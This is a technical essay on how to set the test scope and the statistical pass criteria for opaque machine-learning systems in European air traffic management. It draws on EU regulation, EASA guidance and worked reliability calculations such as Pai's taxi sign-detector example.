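# Setting the scope and pass criteria for validating opaque machine-learning systems in air traffic management

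## How air traffic software is approved, and what an opaque model changes

Air traffic management (ATM) comprises the services that keep aircraft apart and regulate traffic flow, and the systems that support those services. Most of the software in those systems consists of explicit rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from recorded data, and many such models are opaque, meaning that nobody can trace their outputs to rules a person can read and check. Before a new system goes into service, someone has to decide under what conditions to test it and what result counts as a pass. The usual ways of deciding both depend on readable code more than they first appear to.

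A passenger flight from Madrid to Copenhagen passes through most of the systems in question. Hours before departure, flow managers compare the forecast traffic with the number of aircraft each block of airspace can take, and may hold the flight on the ground. In the Madrid tower, a controller, who is licensed to issue instructions to aircraft, clears it to taxi and take off. Approach controllers handle the climb. Area control centres handle the cruise, each passing the flight to the next. Their computers exchange the flight's data under requirements that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1771* (2023) carried over from older law. Radar stations track the aircraft, and software warns of an impending loss of separation, when two aircraft would be closer than the prescribed minimum distance (in the cruise, commonly 5 nautical miles for aircraft less than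 1,000 feet apart in height). Near Copenhagen, another approach controller spaces the arrivals, and a crew that cannot land safely breaks off the landing and goes around.

Researchers have tried machine learning at nearly all of these steps. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust in Automated ATM*, Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos (2021) listed conflict detection, trajectory prediction, delay forecasting and runway occupancy among the applications, and found that operational use lagged well behind published research. They attributed part of the lag to assurance methods developed for deterministic systems with known risks.

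### Who approves what

In Europe, approval applies first to a change in the service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which has applied in full since January 2020, governs these changes. Its central concept is the functional system, meaning the procedures, people and equipment, including software, that together perform an ATM function. A provider changes its functional system when it replaces one warning tool with another, or when it keeps the tool but rewrites the controllers' instructions for using it.

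The provider notifies the supervisory authority, usually a national one, and informs other providers affected by the change. It then carries out a safety assessment, which must cover the elements that change and their interfaces with the rest of the system and with the operating context. The assessment must also cover the whole life of the change, including the transition into service, and the planned degraded modes, in which the service continues with part of the system out of action. Within this scope, the provider identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and reduces them where necessary, verifies that the change meets the criteria, and specifies what it will monitor afterwards.

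The regulation sets its pass mark through safety criteria but gives no figure for them. The provider chooses each criterion and justifies it for the change at hand. Each must be specific and verifiable, and must express either a quantitative level of risk or another measure related to risk. Together, the criteria should predict that the system will be as safe after the change as before. A provider can depart from this by arguing that later improvement will offset a temporary reduction in safety, or that a permanent reduction brings other benefits. The as-safe-as-before test drew many objections during drafting. STAC (2020), the technical centre of the French civil aviation authority, recorded one from commenters who thought the test inconsistent with the need for a set of criteria that demonstrates the overall safety objective.

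The provider puts all of this into an argument, which the regulation defines as a claim supported by a body of evidence through inferences. It has to argue that its criteria are valid, that the change will satisfy them, and that it will continue to do so. The authority does not review every change, but it must review at least those where the likelihood that the argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider, combined with the severity of the possible consequences, is significant. A provider's first machine-learning tool will nearly always be unfamiliar, so severity will probably decide whether the authority reviews it. After a review, the authority approves the argument, possibly with conditions, or rejects it with reasons. The provider may put into service only the parts of a reviewed change whose argument has been approved.

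Under a differently worded test, organisations that supply radar data, weather reports or other supporting services must give assurance that the service will behave "only as specified in the specified context". That assurance is difficult to give for a trained model because "only" covers everything the model might do.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) also requires an attestation for the equipment itself, in one of three grades. Equipment for communication between controllers and pilots, and equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft or prevent collisions, needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Navigation and surveillance equipment needs a declaration from an approved design or production organisation. Equipment for flow management, airspace management, weather and aeronautical information needs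 only a statement of compliance from the provider. The Commission reserved the certificate, the strictest grade, for air traffic control because controllers issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart. The same trajectory predictor could therefore need a certificate in a controller's conflict tool but only a statement of compliance in a flow manager's planning tool. Until 12 September 2028, equipment in the upper two grades may still enter service on a statement of compliance, according to EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation*.

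In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both runs air traffic control and regulates it, so one branch of the agency oversees another. The United States and Europe use the same software standard, called DO-278A in the United States and ED-109A in Europe. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, describes it as the primary document that authorities such as the FAA and EASA use to approve ground-based software.

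### Verification, validation and the boundary of a test

Engineers who build such systems distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements and the system built to them suit the real operation. A warning tool that gives its alert exactly two minutes before a predicted conflict, as its specification requires, passes verification. It fails validation if controllers working a busy sector find that two minutes is too late to be useful. The European rules include both kinds of checking, in slightly different terms. The provider verifies that the change meets the safety criteria and argues separately that the criteria are valid.

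A validation exercise is a planned trial that gathers evidence for the second kind of check. It may be a simulation with working controllers, a replay of recorded traffic, or a period when the new tool runs beside the old one but nobody acts on its output. Its validation scope is the functions, conditions, traffic and people it covers. Its acceptance criterion is the result, fixed in advance, that counts as a pass.

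In *HUCAN*, a European research project on certifying advanced automation, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues set the scope and pass criteria in the first of seven assessment steps. Assessors and stakeholders agree on the boundaries of the operational area, the functions, equipment, procedures and people in scope, and the performance criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable results. Disturbances such as sensor errors, unusual weather and human slips come two steps later. The drawback is that an assessor who discovers an important condition in step three has to go back and redraw the boundary.

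A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which it is designed to work. This differs from the scope of a validation exercise, which covers only a sample of those conditions. A landing-spacing tool, for example, might have an ODD of one airport, two runways and winds up to a certain strength. Nobody can test every combination of wind, traffic and aircraft type within that range, so any approval depends on some reason to believe that the untested combinations resemble the tested ones.

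### What the code gives the tester

For conventional software, that reason comes from traceability. Regulation 482/2008 once made traceability a legal requirement for European providers. One annex, *Requirements applying to the software assurance level referred to in Article 4(2)*, obliged them to trace each software safety requirement to the level of design at which they demonstrated that the software satisfied it. When the 2017 regulation replaced that law, EASA's *Software assurance level requirements for safety assessment of changes* (2017) proposed moving the detailed provisions into "acceptable means of compliance", which are non-binding. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, but it may propose another method if it can show that the method meets the same safety objective. So European law does not exclude an opaque model merely because the usual software process cannot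 handle it, but the provider must find a substitute that persuades the authority.

Air traffic software usually follows the process in ED-109A, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2012), published by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics. EASA named it among the standards that providers could use. Engineers break a system-level safety requirement down into software requirements, then a design, then code, and record every link. They can then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and trace each piece of code back to its requirement. The effort required depends on the stakes. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) asks for confidence "consistent with the criticality" of what the software has to do.

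Suppose, as an invented and much simplified example, that a warning tool must raise an alert when two aircraft are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The code is a single decision with two conditions. A tester gets an alert at 4 miles and 800 feet, but none at 4 miles and 1,200 feet or at 6 miles and 800 feet. The first and second results show that the vertical condition affects the outcome by itself, and the first and third show the same for the horizontal condition. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, and NASA's software handbook recommends it partly because it makes testers try edge cases that weaker coverage measures miss. A few more tests at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 miles, and on either side of 1,000 feet, would catch a "less than or equal to" typed by mistake.

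About half a dozen tests then stand for an unlimited number of aircraft pairs, because the tester has read the code and seen that no line refers to aircraft type, time of day or position on the map. A result for an Airbus near Lyon at noon also holds for a Boeing near Kraków at midnight, since both follow the same path through the program.

Coverage analysis checks for code that the tests never execute. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), which concerns the sister standard for airborne software, describes the goal of this analysis as showing that the tests drawn from the requirements are adequate, or else producing the data needed to refine them. If someone had added a special case for one airline that wasn't in the requirements, the tests would not execute those lines, and the analysis would reveal the gap.

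The method has gaps. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski warns that some tools test each function in isolation, which misses faults in how functions pass data and control to one another. But a reviewer can describe this kind of fault and look for it in the code.

### Two problems with one cause

A neural network could replace the two-condition rule after learning from recorded traffic which pairs of aircraft need an alert. Engineers can still trace and review its program, but the program does little except multiply and add in the same order for every input. A single test may therefore execute every line, whereas full coverage of the conventional rule took some thought. Full coverage of the network's program is almost meaningless, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights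 set in training. No group of weights corresponds to "less than 1,000 feet", so engineers cannot trace the requirement to specific weights.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) reviews the existing standards for safety-critical airborne and ground systems and assesses whether they are compatible with the way developers typically build machine-learning components. It also outlines what a new standard would need and the steps towards writing it, which suggests that the SAE committee considered the existing standards insufficient.

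The loss first affects the scope of a test, because nobody knows which inputs belong together for the network, whereas the tester knew this for the simple rule. The network may have learned that alerts were rare at night in the training data, or that one aircraft type climbs steeply, and may combine such cues in ways that are not in any specification. A correct output at 4 miles and 800 feet is therefore only weak evidence about 4.1 miles and 790 feet, and even weaker evidence about the same geometry with a different aircraft type.

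The ODD does not show the tester where the model's behaviour changes. People write it in their own categories (runway, wind, season), and the model's behaviour may change along lines that cut across them. Sanchez Hernandez and her co-authors found in their review that many models had been trained on a limited set of routes, times of year, aircraft types and weather, and that the predictions were reliable only where the traffic resembled the training data. They also surveyed 34 experts, including controllers, airport specialists and software developers, who wanted explanations of when a tool is likely to perform badly. Such explanations would have to identify the model's real boundaries, which the tester does not know.

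The other difficulty concerns the pass criterion. Any pass mark for an opaque model is based on the number of correct outputs in a sample of trials. Conventional software has to reach its pass marks too, but reviewers can also read its code, which gives them an independent reason to expect the test results to hold for untested inputs. An opaque model gives them no such reason.

Suppose two models each give 99% correct outputs on the same recorded traffic, so both meet a pass mark of 98%. The first model's errors follow no pattern. The second is wrong about every flight by one rare aircraft type, which makes up 1% of the traffic, and right about everything else. If an airline bases more of that type at the airport the next year and its share rises to 5%, the first model still gets about 99% right, but the second falls to 95% and would now fail. Nobody could have predicted this from the original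 scores, which were identical. If the second model had been rule-based code, someone reading it might well have noticed that the aircraft type was missing.

Testing can provide useful evidence about an opaque model. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines on trial results when the mechanism is only partly understood. If the test cases are a fair random sample of the operation, statistics can bound the average error rate however obscure the model is, although the number of cases needed rises steeply as the tolerable rate falls. Sampling cannot provide assurance about particular situations that the sample barely covered, or about an operation that has since changed. Those cases matter most in air traffic, because dangerous encounters are rare and traffic patterns shift with every timetable.

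### Opacity without randomness or change

Discussions of machine learning in aviation often conflate opacity with two other properties. Lanzi and colleagues, for instance, explain why conventional certification is inadequate by noting in one sentence that AI models are data-driven, are opaque and may be non-deterministic. A single model can have all three properties, but they are separable and call for different remedies.

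Randomness means that the same input can give different outputs. A trained network with frozen weights is opaque but usually not random. If it receives the same radar picture twice, it returns the same answer, apart perhaps from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. A traffic simulator that draws random wind values, by contrast, can have code that anyone can read. Testers can deal with randomness by fixing the random seed, or by repeating each case many times and studying the spread. Repetition doesn't help with opacity, because testers learn no more about a neighbouring case from a thousand identical answers than from one.

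The other property is that a model can change after release. Some models keep learning in service, and a developer can retrain any model on newer data. In both cases, the system in use is no longer the one that passed. European law already has a procedure for this, since a modification to the functional system is a change that the provider must notify and assess. A developer can also avoid the problem by freezing the model. The old test results then still apply to the system in use, but the reasons behind its outputs remain hidden. Freezing also doesn't prevent failures caused by changes in traffic, such as that of the second model in the example above, which failed without being retrained.

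### Where a pass mark can come from

The law leaves the figure to the provider, who needs a source for it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It gives a widely applicable list of three sources for risk acceptance criteria: an existing system to compare the new one with, existing standards for safety-critical systems, and the views of stakeholders, including domain experts and users.

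Comparing the model with the existing system fits European law best, because the default test there is already whether the service stays as safe as before. The provider also doesn't have to defend an absolute number. But the comparison requires a measured baseline, and many services have never counted how often their current tools or controllers err at the exact task the model would take over. Equal error totals can also hide an increase in risk. For example, the new tool might miss as many conflicts as the old one, but in heavy traffic instead of mostly in light traffic, where a controller has time to notice.

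Standards are authoritative and reduce the need for argument, and they supply figures for some quantities, such as minimum separation. The software standard ED-109A, however, mainly sets objectives for the development process, and these assume that engineers can trace requirements down to code. A provider can adopt the level of rigour in ED-109A, but the standard does not give a tolerable error rate for a neural network.

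The remaining option is judgement, which Hawkins and colleagues expect to be based on a scientific understanding of the processes involved, the legal and ethical setting, personal experience, or the study of similar systems and their failures, rather than on mere opinion. Controllers are well placed to judge how a late alert affects them. They have much less experience of how trained models fail, so they may decide what is tolerable by assuming the faults they know from radar and rule-based tools. Those faults tend to be visible and to recur in recognisable circumstances.

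The criterion, whatever its source, at first applies to the whole system, and someone has to work out the model's share. AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input. If a conventional component provides redundancy, the requirements on the model may be less strict. A human may also provide oversight or fallback, though Hawkins and colleagues say the allocation should account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

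The share then has to become something measurable. In the AMLAS road-traffic example, the car must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the boxes it draws around people in an image be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A box 10% too large may still be unsafe at 50 metres, so AMLAS includes a separate activity for validating the requirement before anyone tests the model against it.

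## Deriving a pass threshold from a safety target for an aircraft braking system

The most complete worked example of deriving a neural network's pass mark from a safety target is for equipment on board an aircraft, not an air traffic system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the pass mark for an emergency braking system whose network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, then calculates the number of test images needed. An air traffic provider would start from its own safety criteria, but the later steps would be much the same.

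A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and the network searches each image for a sign. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The same equipment could also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

### From a missed sign to a failure budget

The alert guards against accidents in which the aircraft enters a prohibited area, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction, or rolls onto a surface not meant for aircraft, such as a road. Aircraft designers grade each failure by its worst credible effect and give each grade a quantitative safety objective, the highest average probability they will accept. Pilots already watch for the signs, so the alert helps only a distracted crew. Its failure therefore counts as minor, a grade that covers effects such as "a slight increase in workload for the crew", and FAA guidance accepts a minor failure once in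 1,000 flight hours. Automatic braking might well need a stricter grade, because an unexpected stop is itself a hazard.

Engineers then divide this allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause the overall failure. An alert may fail to appear because of a failure in the cockpit warning system, the controller that triggers it, other hardware, or the sign detection. Pai keeps the budget from a 2024 case study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allows sign detection 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Adjusting for flights that last four hours and pass two signs on average gives a budget of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

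Putting a network into a fault tree departs from normal practice. Fault trees use failure probabilities, which suit hardware because it fails at random, but the aviation software standards deliberately avoid them for software. Pai argues that a network can have a failure probability even though nothing random happens inside it, because the images it receives occur in varying proportions and wrong answers therefore occur with some long-run frequency. That frequency depends on the airport as well as the network, so the same software would have a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

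### Six sightings in twelve images

The system bases each decision on 12 successive images. Dmitriev and colleagues chose that number using the aircraft's top taxiing speed (30 knots), its braking power, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At 30 knots the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, to spot the sign.

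A simple rule confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the system fails only if the network misses the sign 7 times or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the sum of

C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 this comes to 2 in 10,000, exactly the budget. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. So a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a function that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations. The confirmation rule makes up the whole difference.

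| What the requirement applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The alert | At most 1 malfunction in 1,000 flight hours |
| Sign detection as a whole | Fewer than 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 taxi operations |
| The confirmation rule | At least 6 sightings in 12 images |
| The network, over all images it will meet | At most 12.4% missed |
| The network, on test data | At most 10% missed |
| The network, within one set of 12 images | At most 18.7% missed |

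The last figure, the average share of misses plus one standard deviation, is an odd requirement. A network that misses exactly 10% of images would exceed it in about one set in nine, because three misses are enough, even though the confirmation rule tolerates six.

Other combinations would also meet the budget. Requiring seven sightings would lower the permitted miss rate to below 9%, while requiring five would raise it to a little over 17%. Dmitriev and colleagues had settled on five sightings and a miss rate of 19%, using a different probability formula, the Poisson distribution. By Pai's formula, those values give about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the budget. Requiring fewer sightings also makes it easier for false ones to trigger an alert, but the derivation doesn't account for this because it covers only situations where a sign is present. Pai concedes that leaving out false detections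 makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### Errors that come together

The derivation rests on these assumptions:

- The camera works, is steady and calibrated, and its images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order.
- Processing before the network adds nothing misleading to the images.
- The scene contains no other object that the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign.
- The network's miss rate stays constant, which requires a stable mix of operating conditions.
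- A miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely.

Pai acknowledges that the last assumption is false. Twelve images taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides the sign in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate means the system fails on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the budget.

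Much milder clustering can also push the failure rate over the budget. Suppose a network misses 9% of images in ordinary light but half of them in low sun, and that one in every 100 approaches to a sign takes place in low sun. Its overall miss rate is about 9.4%, so it passes the test on single images. But in low sun it misses at least seven of 12 images on 39% of approaches. Those approaches alone bring the overall failure rate to 39 in 10,000, nearly 20 times the budget.

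Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences, against both the budget for whole taxi operations and the figure for single images. This answers the objection, but it also means that meeting the 10% figure is not enough to justify accepting the system. A developer can use the figure as a training target, but an assessor who relied on it alone would pass the network in the example above. Only a test on whole approaches would reveal the problem.

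### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the braking system fails on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would therefore need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

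The test can also fail a good system. A system that just meets Pai's 10% requirement, and whose errors are independent, would have a failure rate of 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. It would have less than an even chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. Engineers can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but they then need about 23,700 approaches for the same confidence.

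If the limit has to hold separately in each of k conditions, so that a good average cannot hide poor performance in one of them, engineers need k times as many trials. Showing that the limit holds with 95% confidence in each of ten conditions does not give 95% confidence that it holds in all ten. Engineers can reach that overall confidence by raising the confidence in each condition to 99.5%, which nearly doubles the number of trials.

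| Highest tolerable failure rate | One condition | Ten conditions, 95% confidence in each | Ten conditions, 95% confidence in all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,990 | 5,280 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 3 million | about 5.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | about 300 million | about 530 million |

Testing each combination of conditions separately quickly increases the number of trials needed. Two runways, four seasons and three bands of visibility make 24 combinations. Even to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, each combination needs 299 clean trials, or 7,176 in total. If one combination occurs on only one flight in 1,000, an airport has to handle about 299,000 flights to collect 299 examples of it.

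The trials must also resemble the operation. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines the acceptance criterion as the probability that a model meets its guarantees, weighting each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly for a complex operation. Testers usually weight every test case equally, so the accuracy of the measured rate depends on how closely the test set matches real traffic. Burton adds that failures are not spread evenly over the inputs, and concludes that a pass rate will usually need support from other evidence about the model's weaknesses.

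Testing takes impractically long when the safety target is very strict. In the classic example, from Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

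Butler and Finelli also tested a proposed shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in the failure rate. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs are slow to find because they seldom cause a failure.

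These arguments concern extreme targets. Butler and Finelli reserved the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, and the braking alert's target of 1 in 1,000 is far easier to test. They also found that systems that receive inputs slowly can be tested faster than they run in service. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 16 months. Many air traffic tools give one answer per flight instead of ten per second, so fast replay should help them more than it helps flight controls. However, recorded traffic contains a limited number of independent situations, and someone has to judge whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

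Littlewood and Strigini (1993) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, using a Bayesian method in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. If the assessor starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that software survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

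Littlewood and Strigini also gave an example from air traffic control. The FAA's planned Advanced Automation System included a computer system that was allowed no more than 3 seconds of downtime a year. They doubted that total downtime was the right quantity to limit, because many short outages, or certain kinds of wrong output, may be more dangerous than one long outage. A test that measured only total downtime would not show whether the system avoided these failures.

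Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers were correct. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

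### Counting evidence from before the test

The requirement of 3/p failure-free trials assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the system beforehand. Assessors usually know something, such as how the developer built the system and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian methods can use that evidence, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify so much detail, and a distribution chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than they intended.

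Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and then uses the worst result that any complete prior consistent with that statement could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m cases correctly, including when testers have seen no failures. The worst prior always places all its probability on a few particular failure rates. Nobody needs to believe in such a prior, and a different claim about the same system can have a different worst prior.

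Suppose that, before any testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the braking system fails on at most 5 approaches in 100,000. The worst case puts all of that 90% probability at exactly this rate and the other 10% just above the limit of 2 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. About 5,000 approaches without a failure then raise the confidence that the system meets the limit to 95%. Without prior evidence, reaching 95% takes 15,000. If the assessor starts at 50% confidence instead of 90%, the same calculation gives almost 20,000, more than are required without prior evidence.

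Research on self-driving cars shows the same two-sided effect. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used conservative inference because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses this approach and concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make the mileage feasible. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that, in an example with 43 fatalities, conservative inference needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

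Correlation between tests is a problem here too. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conservative result considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how, when the prior evidence is weak, a growing number of clean runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence. The successes may come in long streaks because the cases resemble one another, even though the true failure rate is slightly too high. Twelve images of one taxiway sign could easily produce such a streak.

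For an opaque model, the prior is the weak point. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose to base it on development activities and newer techniques for verifying networks, which have to replace the review of readable code. A developer's track record adds little. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n earlier projects, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails, and few developers have put ten neural networks into safety-critical service.

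### Bounds on the error beyond the test data

The zero-failure rule is no use for Pai's requirement on single images, since a network that may miss 10% of them will certainly miss some in a test. The tester needs to know how far the measured miss rate can lie from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives an answer for n independent images from the real operation:

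Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Pai chooses a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true rate lies outside it. The inequality gives a minimum of 26,393 images. The images have to be independent, so 12 images of the same sign don't count as 12 independent images. If engineers take only one image from each approach, they need 26,393 approaches, more than the 15,000 clean approaches that would test the whole system directly.

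Hoeffding's inequality requires many images because it holds for any error rate and any distribution of the data. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could give smaller samples where its assumptions hold, and for a miss rate near 10% it would need only about 6,800 images. For rare errors, the inequality requires far more cases than necessary. To estimate an error rate to within 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, it needs about 18 billion cases, while the zero-failure rule needs 300,000 error-free ones.

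It also applies only to held-out data, meaning data not used to build or choose the model. If a developer tries 1,000 candidate networks on the same test set and keeps the best, that network may have scored best partly by luck. The inequality can be adjusted for this by making it cover all 1,000 networks at once, which raises the number of images required from about 26,400 to about 50,400.

The same reasoning is impractical for training data, because training selects one network from every possible setting of the weights. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Covering them all with Pai's tolerance would take about 77 billion training images. With 26,393 images, the guarantee is only that the true and measured error rates differ by no more than about 20, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

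Researchers have developed tighter bounds based on a model's complexity, for example on how many patterns it could fit or how large its weights are. These generalisation bounds put an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. They are much smaller than the crude count above, but for large networks they are often still too loose to use. Many of them cover every network of a given kind, including ones that memorise their training data, while training in practice tends to find networks that do far better.

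The question matters for regulation because EASA's objectives for machine learning include quantifiable generalisation guarantees and a check of the expected bounds against test data (EASA, 2024). *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a 2020 study by EASA and the company Daedalean, classified the available bounds in a grid. MLEAP, a two-year research project carried out for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, updated the grid and then tried selected bounds on small public problems and aviation applications.

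The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem et al., 2024) found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Different architectures also behaved differently, so a conclusion from one method did not carry over easily to others. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better scores to models that generalised worse. The project therefore recommended supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

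Pai's sign detector is a deep convolutional network, the type commonly used for images, so it is unlikely to have a usable bound. The evidence for it would have to come mainly from held-out data. A small network that takes a few numbers as input, such as distances and speeds, has a better chance of a usable bound, and engineers can sometimes formally prove properties of such networks.

### Industrial practice at Airbus

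*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, describes a ten-step statistical validation that starts from the data instead of a failure budget. It validates a network used in place of slow structural calculations. From 26 inputs, such as loads and position on the fuselage, the network predicts how close a panel is to each of six kinds of structural failure.

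An early step checks whether the test set is fair. The method groups cases by category, such as location on the aircraft, and measures the distance from each test case to the nearest training case. A test case that almost duplicates a training case doesn't show how the network performs on new data, and one far from every training case lies in a region where the network had little training data. The test set passes if at least 95% of its cases fall between these extremes.

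Later steps examine where the errors occur. On about a million test cases, the predictions for one kind of failure had a coefficient of determination of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match with the true values. Yet extreme errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, and some of them dangerously understated the risk of failure. The errors also varied far more at four positions around the fuselage than elsewhere. Neither problem would have been visible in an overall score. The pipeline also includes ways to define where the model applies, similar to the out-of-distribution checks used in landing spacing.

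The last step attaches a margin to each prediction and checks on fresh data that the margin contains the true value 95% of the time. The individual margins met this target. In their proposal for combining margins, Lacasa and colleagues wrongly describe the overlap as the most conservative choice. The overlap cannot be wider than any of the margins, so it misses the true value at least as often as each of them does.

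The 95% used throughout is a statistical convention, and nothing in the pipeline connects it to a tolerable risk of structural failure. Pai's 10%, though it looks much laxer, follows from a stated hazard and budget, so an assessor who disagrees with it can point to the step they dispute.

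## European guidance and proposed rules, applied to a conflict detector

In Europe, an applicant (the company or provider seeking approval) has to tie its evidence about a model to a safety assessment, as Pai did for the braking system, but must supply nearly all the figures itself. EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning that covers every branch of aviation, including air traffic services. It published the second issue in March 2024. EASA presents the paper as a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

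The main idea in EASA's guidance is learning assurance, which is meant to do for a trained model what tracing requirements to code does for conventional software. EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model has to generalise, be robust and meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The definition gives no value for either level.

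*Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues, 2022) applies the first issue of the concept paper (December 2021) to a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft in the upper airspace controlled from Zurich. Regulators expect such tools; *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic services. The Zurich tool is a research concept at the lowest level of technical maturity, so it could not have met every objective, but the analysis shows where a real applicant would get stuck.

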